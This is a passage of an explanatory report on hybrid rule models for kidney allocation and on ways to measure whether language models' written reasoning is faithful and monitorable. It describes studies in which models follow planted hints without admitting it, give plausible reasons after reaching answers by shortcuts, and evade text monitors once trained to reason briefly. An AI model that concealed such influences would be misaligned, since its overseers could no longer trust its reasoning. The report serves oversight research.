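A rule can settle a case only if its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. Suppose 58 of 100 matching kidneys had an early taker. The interval runs from 45% to 70%, which includes the threshold of two thirds, so the rule can't settle the case. With 232 of 400, the rate would be the same but the interval would run from 52% to 64%, and the rule could recommend leaving the order. The interval describes the average for a group of kidneys, so a recommendation can still be wrong for a particular one.

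For example, two of the tree's rules describe kidneys of middling quality with little scarring and differ only in the donor's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The interval is 68% to 76% for lower creatinine, so the rule keeps the order, but 38% to 65% for higher creatinine, so the rule leaves it.

The rules determine the decision on a kidney if both sets give the same recommendation, or if only one set gives a recommendation. If neither gives one, or if they contradict each other, the case goes to a reviewer. In practice the reviewer could be a person, but the study used XGBoost.

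### What the rules settled and what they cost

The rules settled 93.5% of the test kidneys. The next table compares the average cost per kidney with what it would have been if XGBoost had decided every case.

| How the hybrid decided | Kidneys | Cost with XGBoost | Cost with the hybrid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rule sets agreed | 17,121 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
| Only the tree gave a recommendation | 1,689 | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
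| Only the forest rules gave one | 1,371 | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| XGBoost decided | 1,393 | 0.202 | 0.202 | none |
| All kidneys | 21,574 | 0.131 | 0.143 | 9.1% |

Out of 21,574 kidneys, the 9.1% increase is equivalent to keeping the standard order for about 256 more that find no early taker. A single decision tree used for every kidney had an average cost of 0.151, about 15% above XGBoost's, so the hybrid avoids part of the increase that comes with full transparency.

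About two thirds of the increase in penalty comes from the 3,060 kidneys, 14.2% of the total, that only one rule set could settle. On these, the rules' penalty is 167 higher than XGBoost's, counting each hard-to-place kidney kept in the standard order as 1. If XGBoost decided these kidneys too, the total extra penalty would fall from 256 to about 89, or 0.004 per kidney. The average penalty would then be 0.135, about 3% above XGBoost alone, and rules would still settle 79.4% of cases.

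The hybrid therefore gets about 190 readable decisions per unit of extra cost where both rule sets agree, but about 18 where only one gives a recommendation. A transplant organisation might well accept the extra cost in the first case but not in the second.

Pollack and colleagues' test data also included 2,738 kidneys that went unused even though their quality scores were better than the level at which patients must give special written consent. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of these to be offered outside the standard order. The hybrid would have flagged 1,920, including some that its XGBoost part decided, or 1,992 if XGBoost also decided the single-rule cases.

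The difference of 159 flagged kidneys illustrates the loss from using readable rules, but it does not mean 159 lost transplants, because the study did not test whether anyone would have accepted a flagged kidney, and the model does not determine where a kidney is sent. The study's estimate that such a system might have flagged about 3,700 of the unused American kidneys in 2023 has the same limitation.

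### Auditing the rules

A reviewer can read a list of rules much faster than thousands of kidney records, and can do it before the system makes any decisions. Pollack and colleagues had 113 rules to check after merging neighbouring parts of the tree that gave the same recommendation. They asked an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 to compare the rules with medical research. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight.

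All eight reversals would keep kidneys in the standard order when the rules would remove them. Six involve rules about signs of acute kidney injury in the donor, including the higher-creatinine rule above. The agent cited research suggesting that such an injury does not necessarily shorten the life of the transplanted kidney. If so, these rules accurately describe what doctors did but are a poor reason to keep doing it. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data had a similar flaw.

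Reversing a rule could still do harm if doctors do not change their habits. For one of the eight rules, the interval for early acceptance was only 7% to 32%. If transplant teams continued to refuse these kidneys, keeping them in the standard order would waste time and might ruin them.

The audit gives another reason to be careful with the single-rule cases. A hypothetical policy based on the agent's proposals would send 32% of those kidneys back to a reviewer, compared with 10% of the kidneys on which both rule sets agreed. It would still leave 81% of the test kidneys eligible for automatic decisions.

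This trial tested the method and should not be treated as a clinical review. The agent chose its own research papers and criteria, and its instructions encouraged it to keep or reverse rules. It wrote specific reasons for the eight reversals and several referrals, but sorted most of the other rules by group. The researchers say doctors still need to check the results. Until they do, nobody knows how many bad rules the agent missed or how many good ones it questioned.

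The study also counts a decision as correct if it matches whether transplant teams accepted the kidney early, regardless of how the recipient fared. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes the same limitation in a system that learns from doctors' prescriptions, which depend partly on which drugs are available and affordable. Acceptance habits also changed, with early acceptance falling from 72% of kidneys in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. Because the test kidneys came from the same years as the training data, the study does not show how well the rules would work in later years.

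### Who is left with the opaque model

The rules work best on obvious cases. The two rule sets agreed on about 95% of the kidneys with the worst quality scores, but on only 56% of those with slightly better scores. XGBoost was right for 85% of the kidneys on which the rule sets agreed and for 70% of those left to XGBoost. A hybrid model with high rule coverage can therefore look easier to check than it is, because its overseer gets clear reasons for the easy decisions but none for many of the hard ones, where errors are more common.

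Coverage can also differ between groups of people. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* tested four kinds of hybrid on data about reoffending, income and employment. The differences were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of cases. In some models, the rules decided every case in one group and almost none in another. On the reoffending data, one method generally gave African-American defendants fewer readable decisions than other defendants.

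Developers can reduce these differences by limiting the gap in coverage between groups during training. When the researchers set the limit at 5 percentage points, the gap also shrank on new data, with little effect on accuracy. But the limit did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. Often one hybrid sent a person's case to the rules while an equally accurate hybrid sent the same case to the opaque model.

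Passing the remaining cases to people instead of an opaque model also has drawbacks. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes that needless referrals can delay care and add to doctors' work. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) adds that the experts may be wrong, perhaps more often for some groups, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for a shared decision. In the kidney study, people would have to review 1,393 cases if one rule set were enough to decide on a kidney, and 4,453 if both had to agree. The study used XGBoost in place of human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would have decided those cases better or worse.

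## Measuring whether a language model's written reasoning is reliable

A hospital could use a language model instead of boosted trees for the cases its rules cannot decide, so that its overseers would have a chain of thought to read for the hardest cases. Reading it helps only if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Researchers have several ways to measure this, and a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

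### Why a chain of thought is evidence and not a readout

The terms of a logistic regression show its whole computation, which is adding them up. Korbak and colleagues compare a language model's chain of thought to the activity in one layer of the network, which is only part of the process.

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it as working memory. Suppose a model calculates a child's drug dose from weight, kidney function and three interacting medicines. If it needs the written intermediate results to finish, an overseer who finds a wrong weight in the text has probably found the cause of a wrong dose. If the model is instead recognising a common rash, it may not need any steps, and the reasoning it writes before its answer could be a justification that played no part in the diagnosis.

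Even when the steps are necessary, they may leave out part of the model's reasoning. The dose calculation could be complete and correct while the text omits that the model chose the drug because a referral note suggested it. In principle, a model could also use words in a sense that no reader would understand. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use language as people do.

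### Rating legibility and coverage

The cheapest method is to have a second language model grade the written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have the grader score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, which must be in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would have needed to reach the same answer. They average the grades and divide by four, so a model whose reasoning is graded 4 on nine questions and 2 on a tenth scores 95%.

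A test of the grader used a chemistry problem about balancing a reaction. A full derivation earned 4 for both legibility and coverage. Cutting more and more of the steps, until the text only announced a plan to solve the problem, lowered the coverage grade as expected. Replacing the explanations with flowery language, and finally with random characters, lowered the legibility grade.

The researchers graded only correct answers to difficult questions, which the models probably needed the written steps to answer. Five models scored between 97% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95% and 99.4% for coverage. The researchers consider most of the differences negligible, so these scores give a hospital little help in choosing among the models. The scores are more useful for detecting a large drop in a later version of a model.

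Emmons and colleagues say their ratings do not measure faithfulness. A clear and complete argument gets the highest rating even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Their procedure also leaves out wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

### Predicting the model's answers to related cases

Someone who knows how a model decides should be able to predict what it will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measure. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question and the tested model's answer. It then guesses how the tested model will answer a related question, first without the tested model's explanation and then with it. The normalized simulatability gain is

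(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right in 72 of 100 related cases without the explanation and 81 with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 28 cases, a score of 32%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score means they mislead the predictor.

The related questions come from real records that differ in only one or two facts. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two women whose records are identical except that one has a low genetic risk of diabetes and the other a medium risk. Olmo3-7B, a small open model, answered that the first did not have diabetes and the second did. Its reasoning about the first woman set genetic risk aside and named blood glucose as the main factor. After reading this reasoning,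 all three predictors wrongly expected the same answer for the second woman. Without the reasoning, all three correctly predicted that the answer would change.

Such failures are not typical. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. On average, every model's explanations improved predictions of its behavior, with gains from 11% to 37%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. This is the best evidence that language models' explanations contain information about how the models behave.

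This result is weaker evidence that models know why they gave an answer. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models), so roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer. That may be enough for an overseer who wants to predict the model's behaviour, but one looking for an influence that no outsider would guess has to rely on the remaining tenth.

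The measure also penalises models that answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because no explanation can make them fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, this inconsistency set a ceiling of 78%, and the measured gain was 36%. The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points of accuracy from the explanations and the other three gained 11 or 12, because the strongest two guessed better without explanations.

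Average scores hide the most misleading explanations, and depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. On the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but no more likely when race, sex or age changed. The result for race, sex and age might reassure a bank, although it comes from a single dataset of American census records.

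### Planting an influence and looking for it in the text

Researchers can also create an influence themselves, so that they know what the text should reveal. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took 150 medical exam questions and added a sentence in favour of a wrong option, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". A second language model, the monitor, then read only the chain of thought and judged whether the added sentence had influenced the answer. In its simplest form, the score is

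true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose the sentence changes the answer to 40 of 100 questions. The monitor flags 30 of these and also flags 6 of the other 60. Its true positive rate is 75% and its true negative rate is 90%, for a score of 0.675. A monitor that flags everything has a true negative rate of zero, so it scores zero.

A model might choose the wrong option even without an added sentence suggesting it, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues ask each question many times with and without that sentence. If the model picks the suggested option in 50% of runs with the sentence and 20% without it, the sentence accounts for at least 30 of the 50 percentage points, or 60% of those answers. A monitor that flags 45% of those answers has a true positive rate of 45/60, or 75%.

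On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B scored 0.87, so its text usually revealed the influence. One question concerned a teenager with rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery, who needed the drug dantrolene. According to the added sentence, doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and cited the sentence as its reason. A version trained to write less chose the same drug but gave a clinical argument for it instead, so the monitor had no evidence of the sentence's influence.

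In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from three commercial models from 2025. They added a blunt hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations for these answers, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. The explanations had at most five short steps, whereas Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave their monitor the full chain of thought. A hospital that sees only a brief explanation should therefore not rely on scores from tests of the full chain of thought.

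The result also depends heavily on who judges the text. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 answers from 12 open models that had switched to a planted wrong option. He had three automatic judges decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

| Judge | All hints | Hints that appealed to someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% |
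| Search for set phrases, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 was used to check whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer, which is a stricter test. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first according to the panel and seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4. A published score therefore means little without the judge's name and instructions.

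A planted hint is also easier to check for than most real problems because the monitor can search for something specific. A model that mentions a colleague's opinion may still rely on a pattern like the asthma rule, which it learned in training and nobody has thought to test.

### Removing the clues that a model cites

For the fourth measure, which needs no planted hint, the researcher asks the model which facts its answer rests on. The researcher then deletes those facts from the question one at a time and asks the question again after each deletion. The score is the share of cited facts whose removal changes the answer.

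*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a September 2026 study, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the case of a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. The model cited five concepts in support of its answer, and the researchers removed each one from the case description to see whether the answer changed. It changed when they removed the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or low parathyroid hormone, but not when they removed the cleft palate or small jaw. Three changes out of five gave a score of 0.60. DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone are conclusions rather than findings in the baby, so it is not clear what the researchers deleted for those two.

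The study tested six models this way on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It also had each model answer every question ten times to measure how often the model repeated its answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer when asked again | Removal score | Score for correct answers | Score for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
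| MiniMax | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

MiniMax and DeepSeek-R1 are almost equally accurate, but their removal scores are 0.13 and 0.33. Across all six models, correct answers scored 0.212 and wrong ones 0.398. The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons, a pattern they call the correctness paradox.

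The explanations may have been false, but the test does not establish that. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack whenever at least three of five signs are present. One patient has all five, and the model truthfully cites all five. Removing any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stands and the score is 0. Another patient has exactly three signs, and the model truthfully cites all three. Removing any one changes the diagnosis, so the score is 1. Both explanations are true, and the scores differ only because the first patient has more signs than the diagnosis requires.

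Correct answers probably have several clues behind them more often than wrong ones do, so they would score lower even if every explanation were honest. Easy questions may likewise contain more clues that point the same way, which could explain why MiniMax scored 0.035 on the 102 easiest questions and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. The researchers suggest instead that models rely more on shortcuts when questions are easy. They acknowledge that a deletion can leave redundant clues in place, and they recommend removing several concepts at once.

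The removal score may also reflect unstable answers. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs. If the removal test used the same settings, the model's answer would change at least 27% of the time with nothing removed. Its removal score is 0.28, so the score may contain almost no information about its explanations. Wrong answers are probably less stable than correct ones, which would raise their scores further. The study reports no control in which the researchers deleted an irrelevant phrase or repeated the unchanged question.

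MiniMax and DeepSeek-R1 repeated their answers about equally often, so instability cannot explain the difference between them. Their confidence intervals for correct answers are also far apart, at 0.05 to 0.12 for MiniMax and 0.26 to 0.34 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 may be better at citing the facts that its answers depend on. Or MiniMax may be better at working out the answer from the remaining clues, or may have memorized the questions, which are public. A hospital would prefer DeepSeek-R1 if it is better at citing those facts, but might prefer MiniMax if it is better at working out the answer.

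These results all come from 150 multiple-choice questions, and MiniMax and DeepSeek-R1 each got only 22 of them wrong in the removal test. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and all six models are much weaker than the best models available in late 2026.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on their three commercial models, whose explanations quoted a phrase from the question at each step. Blanking out one phrase at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. They call this a lower bound, because removing single phrases misses clues that work together. They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled correct ones, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithful explanations. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and for the other two models the difference could be due to chance. The removals also lowered average accuracy by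 1 to 5 points, so in total they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses a better design than the exam study to examine predictions about clinical trials, such as whether a trial will end early. Shen deletes all the cited passages together, which deals with redundancy among the cited clues. Shen then deletes the same number of random passages as a control, which the exam study lacks. If both deletions change the prediction equally, the citations were no better than random. Shen also keeps only the cited passages to see whether they are enough to produce the same prediction.

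*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes whether reasoning is necessary for an answer, sufficient for it, and complete. Removing one clue at a time tests only necessity. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical models. It notes that the test by Afolabi and colleagues has no equivalent yet for free-text answers or for patients followed over time.

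### Capability and monitorability

If better models also explained themselves better, an organisation could buy the most accurate one. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju tested this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) by following two small open models through training. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, in subjects such as mathematics, code and science. At each stage, they measured the models' ability and score on planted influences.

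Ability improved in most of the training runs. Monitorability rose quickly during the first 300 steps and then mostly levelled off or fell slightly. Ability and monitorability were weakly and inconsistently related. In mathematics, the more capable versions of one model were easier to monitor, while those of the other were harder.

The training material mattered more. Adding a final stage of exercises in following precise instructions raised the best score of the larger model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.54 to 0.64, and that of the smaller model from 0.42 to 0.57. Developers can therefore improve monitorability, and a buyer cannot infer it from a model's test scores.

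Both models are very small by current standards, and the comparison was between stages of training rather than between products. But Mayne and colleagues found something similar with a different measure. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain in prediction rose with model size from 11% to 36%. Commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%. Very weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, more capable models did not reliably do better.

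Xiong and colleagues also found lower scores on harder tasks, such as larger logic puzzles. This seems to contradict the idea that written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do without it. They suggest that when a problem is beyond a model's ability, the model may take the planted answer without showing how. If so, the most informative reasoning would come from tasks that the model can do but only by writing out the steps.

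The researchers also warn of a "false sense of monitorability". Monitorability scores were higher when the model gave more weight to the question, and often lower when the answer drew more on the reasoning. A model might therefore mention a planted hint because it follows the question closely, even if its answer depends little on what it has written. To check this, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed too. The two tests mostly agreed for Qwen3-4B, but less so for the smaller model outside mathematics.

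### What a deployer can compare

Because accuracy and monitorability are only loosely related, an organisation may find two language models that are about equally accurate but differ in how easy they are to monitor. The Rashomon set offers the same opportunity with decision trees. But one score is not enough to choose between the models. MiniMax and DeepSeek-R1 had very different removal scores, yet in Young's data Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the planted hint at similar rates, 73% and 75% of cases respectively. This comparison is only approximate because the clinical study used a smaller version of the DeepSeek model.

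Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results with each model. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. Organisations will therefore often have to run their own tests, on their own cases and with the text their overseers will see.

A planted-influence test most closely resembles an overseer's job. A hospital could add a referring doctor's mistaken guess to old cases, and a bank could change an applicant's postcode. Each should use the same cases, monitor and instructions for both models. Repeating the test with a second monitor would show how much the result depends on the first, and staff should check a sample by hand.

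The test needs many cases. If a monitor flags 30 of 40 influenced answers, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from 60% to 86%, which is too wide to separate two similar models. If it flags 300 of 400, the interval runs from 71% to 79%. Since a hint changes only some answers, finding 400 influenced ones may take 1,000 cases or more.

An organisation with tables of past cases can also measure how well each model's explanations predict its answers to similar cases, and count the explanations that mislead every predictor. It can set minimum ratings for legibility and coverage. A removal test is worth adding only if it deletes the cited clues together and includes random deletions and repeated questions as controls.

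## What readable reasoning costs in language models

A hospital that wants to read a language model's reasoning may have to accept less accurate answers, pay for more computing and wait longer, or give up models whose makers do not show customers the full text. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the term "monitorability tax" for the weaker performance or higher running costs that developers such as OpenAI might have to accept to keep a model's reasoning informative. A buyer's trade-offs differ from a developer's and vary greatly by task.

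### The price in accuracy

To measure how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is readable, researchers can keep the model the same and change only how it reasons. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model. One version answered immediately, one wrote out its steps first, and two used latent reasoning.

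A language model normally turns the numbers in its last layer into a token (a word or part of a word), then takes that token as input when producing the next one. A model with latent reasoning instead feeds the numbers themselves back in for a few steps before it starts writing its answer. Both latent versions learned by imitating written reasoning. CODI trains one model to reason both in writing and latently, and pushes its internal states just before the answer to match. SIM-CoT adds another network that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent one.

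| How the model reasoned | School mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written steps | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Latent, CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

On mathematics, written steps gave about 6 points higher accuracy than latent reasoning, so making the reasoning readable did not lower accuracy. The steps were also very short. When asked how long a man who writes 20 pages a day needs to write three 400-page books, the model wrote only two equations, one for the 1,200 pages and one for the 60 days.

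On everyday questions, the model was 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate when it wrote out its steps than when it used latent reasoning. But the version that did not reason at all did best, which suggests that these questions needed no working memory and that writing steps hurt accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing the latent steps did not lower accuracy on such questions either. Poor written steps may also have contributed, since the model learned to write them from short lists of supporting facts that people had written. An organisation with a task like this could get better answers by asking for no reasoning, but its overseers would then have no reasoning to check.

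These figures come from a model with about a billion weights, and the gaps could be larger, smaller or reversed in the much bigger models that hospitals and banks would use.

### What monitors can recover from latent reasoning

When a model doesn't write out its steps, an overseer can still try to read the numbers inside the network. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. They counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. They used correct hints because a wrong answer that matched the hint would have revealed that the model relied on it. Some of the models hardly used hints, so the researchers trained them to do so.

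A monitor then had to identify the answers that depended on the hint, without seeing how the model answered the question without the hint. Some monitors read text, and others were probes, small programs trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. The table gives each monitor's AUC on questions like those it trained on and on questions from a different collection.

| What the monitor read | Mathematics | New mathematics | Everyday questions | New everyday questions |
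|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Internal activity, written-steps model | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI's latent steps converted to text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Internal activity, CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Internal activity, SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On mathematics, a monitor performed only slightly worse when the reasoning was latent. Converting CODI's latent steps to text produced messy output, but it often contained numbers from the calculation, which raised the monitor's AUC from 0.81 with the answer alone to 0.89. On everyday questions, the converted text was mostly unreadable fragments, and the monitor did no better with it than with the answer alone.

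The written steps were also much less useful on everyday questions, with an AUC of 0.68. In mathematics, 79% of the answers that depended on the hint contradicted the number the model had just calculated, compared with 4% of the rest. On everyday questions the equivalent figures were 26% and 7%, because a model can find plausible support for almost any option. Clinical judgements probably resemble everyday questions more than sums in this respect, so readable steps are likely to reveal a hidden influence less clearly in a hospital than in mathematics.

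Probes were usually the best monitors, but they have practical drawbacks. They need training examples for which the right verdict is known, and they can fail on unfamiliar material. SIM-CoT's probe fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on the new everyday questions, which is close to guessing. A probe also needs the numbers inside the network, and customers who only send questions to a company's servers don't receive them. Finally, a probe detects one influence that somebody has already thought of, whereas a doctor reading written steps might notice something unexpected.

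### The price in money and time

Companies charge for reasoning by the token. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer, and OpenAI bills it at the same rate as the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave that rate as $50 per million tokens for the company's most capable model at the time. At that rate, 500 tokens of reasoning cost 2.5 cents and 20,000 cost a dollar. A lender with a million applications a year would pay between $25,000 and $1 million a year for reasoning.

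Long reasoning can be worth paying for even at a dollar per case. The lender in the earlier example lost 3.50 per application because of 25 extra errors in every 10,000 decisions. If those figures were in dollars, long reasoning would cover its cost by preventing about seven such errors per 10,000 decisions. Having a second model of the same kind read all 20,000 tokens as a monitor would add 20 cents per case, at $10 per million input tokens.

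The time reasoning takes can matter more than the money. A model generates tokens one at a time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, 500 tokens take five seconds and 20,000 take more than three minutes. The longer wait might matter to a doctor with a deteriorating patient, though a mortgage applicant would not notice it.

Most of this overhead comes from the reasoning itself, and an organisation that needs the accuracy would accept it even if nobody read the text. Readability adds overhead only if the model could reach equally good answers with less text and an overseer would learn less from the shorter text.

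### Training models to write less

Developers do train models to reason more briefly, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested what this does to the reasoning. They took three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, and trained each on 2,223 competition mathematics problems in three ways:

- ThinkPrune cuts off any attempt at a fixed limit of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, so the model gets no credit for an answer it has not reached by then.
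- L1 puts a target length in the question and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- GLP, a group length penalty, compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards correct ones that are shorter than the others.

The researchers ran L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving five settings for each model and 15 in all. They then tested the models on other subjects. They measured faithfulness on the seven datasets of Mayne and colleagues, which include patient and bank records, using the same measure, the gain in predicting a model's answers to similar cases.

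Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the results for Qwen3-8B show how much depends on the method:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Tokens per mathematics problem | Mathematics accuracy | General knowledge accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,406 | 92% | 89% | 29.8% |
| ThinkPrune | 1,781 | 91% | 86% | 29.6% |
| GLP | 855 | 91% | 87% | 33.1% |
| L1, target 3,000 | 2,687 | 87% | 84% | 25.3% |
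| L1, target 512 | 347 | 68% | 75% | 30.6% |

GLP shortened the reasoning on the seven faithfulness tests by 65% and raised faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1%. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that faithfulness did not fall. Most of the original text was therefore of no use to an overseer, and the developer could avoid paying for it by giving up one or two points of accuracy. L1 with the shortest target also kept its faithfulness, but it lost 24 points on mathematics, which would make it unacceptable to a hospital however well its reasoning predicts its answers. The L1 versions were tested on far fewer questions, however.

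GLP did not work as well on every model. On Qwen3-4B, it shortened the reasoning by 75% but lowered faithfulness from 32.7% to 23.0%. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on each model, and buyers cannot infer it just from knowing that a model was trained with GLP.

### Why faithfulness fell

In most of the settings where faithfulness fell, more than half of the loss came from models answering the same question differently from one run to the next, rather than from shorter reasoning leaving things out. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

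Olmo3-7B's answers about diabetes show how this happens. The original model answered yes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. Someone who read that reasoning could predict the model's answer for nearly any new patient.

After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of runs for patients with glucose in the diabetic range, about half of runs for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. For 100 women with prediabetic glucose, a reader who applied the glucose rule to the original model would predict no every time and be wrong about once, but with the retrained model the reader would be wrong about 50 times. The faithfulness score for this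 dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, and the share of repeated answers that matched the model's most common one fell from 99.4% to 83.5%.

More text could not have fixed this inconsistency, because the fault was in the model's decisions. It would harm patients even if nobody read the reasoning, since the same woman could get a different answer on another day. A hospital can detect it without reading the reasoning by asking each question ten times, as the researchers did.

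The effect also varied by dataset. On the bank marketing data, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its faithfulness by around 20 points. On the breast cancer records, several versions of Qwen3-8B improved by 10 to 19 points.

### Whether shorter reasoning still reveals outside influences

Shortening the models' reasoning reduced monitorability less than faithfulness. In one test, the models gave advice on a question such as whether clean-energy tax credits are good policy, while a message or document revealed the user's own views. A monitor read the reasoning and judged whether those views had shaped the advice. Shortening the reasoning by up to 70% lowered no model's monitorability score by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter reasoning still mentioned the user's views, since a fact such as the user leaning left takes only a sentence to state.

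The results were less reassuring on medical exam questions that included a sentence favouring a wrong option. Most shortened models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models shortened using L1 with the 512-token target lost more than 0.2, including Qwen3-4B, which fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The added sentence's influence became hard to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B left the sentence out of its reasoning in 40% of answers, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B usually still mentioned it, but presented it as agreeing with its own clinical argument. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A doctor who reads that colleagues "correctly identify" a diagnosis has little reason to suspect that the model gave that diagnosis because of the colleagues' opinion.

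The more training had shortened a model's reasoning from its original length, the greater the loss. Final length predicted the loss poorly. Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a long explanation is complete, and would need the developer to disclose how much the model wrote before training shortened its reasoning.

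Some shortened models were also easier to mislead. Adding a claim that doctors most often choose a certain wrong option made the original Olmo3-7B 25 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the GLP version 39 points more likely. Overseers of such a model would have more bad answers to catch.

All three models are too small to reliably complete long tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps, so the researchers could not test them on such tasks.

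### Restoring reasoning that training has removed

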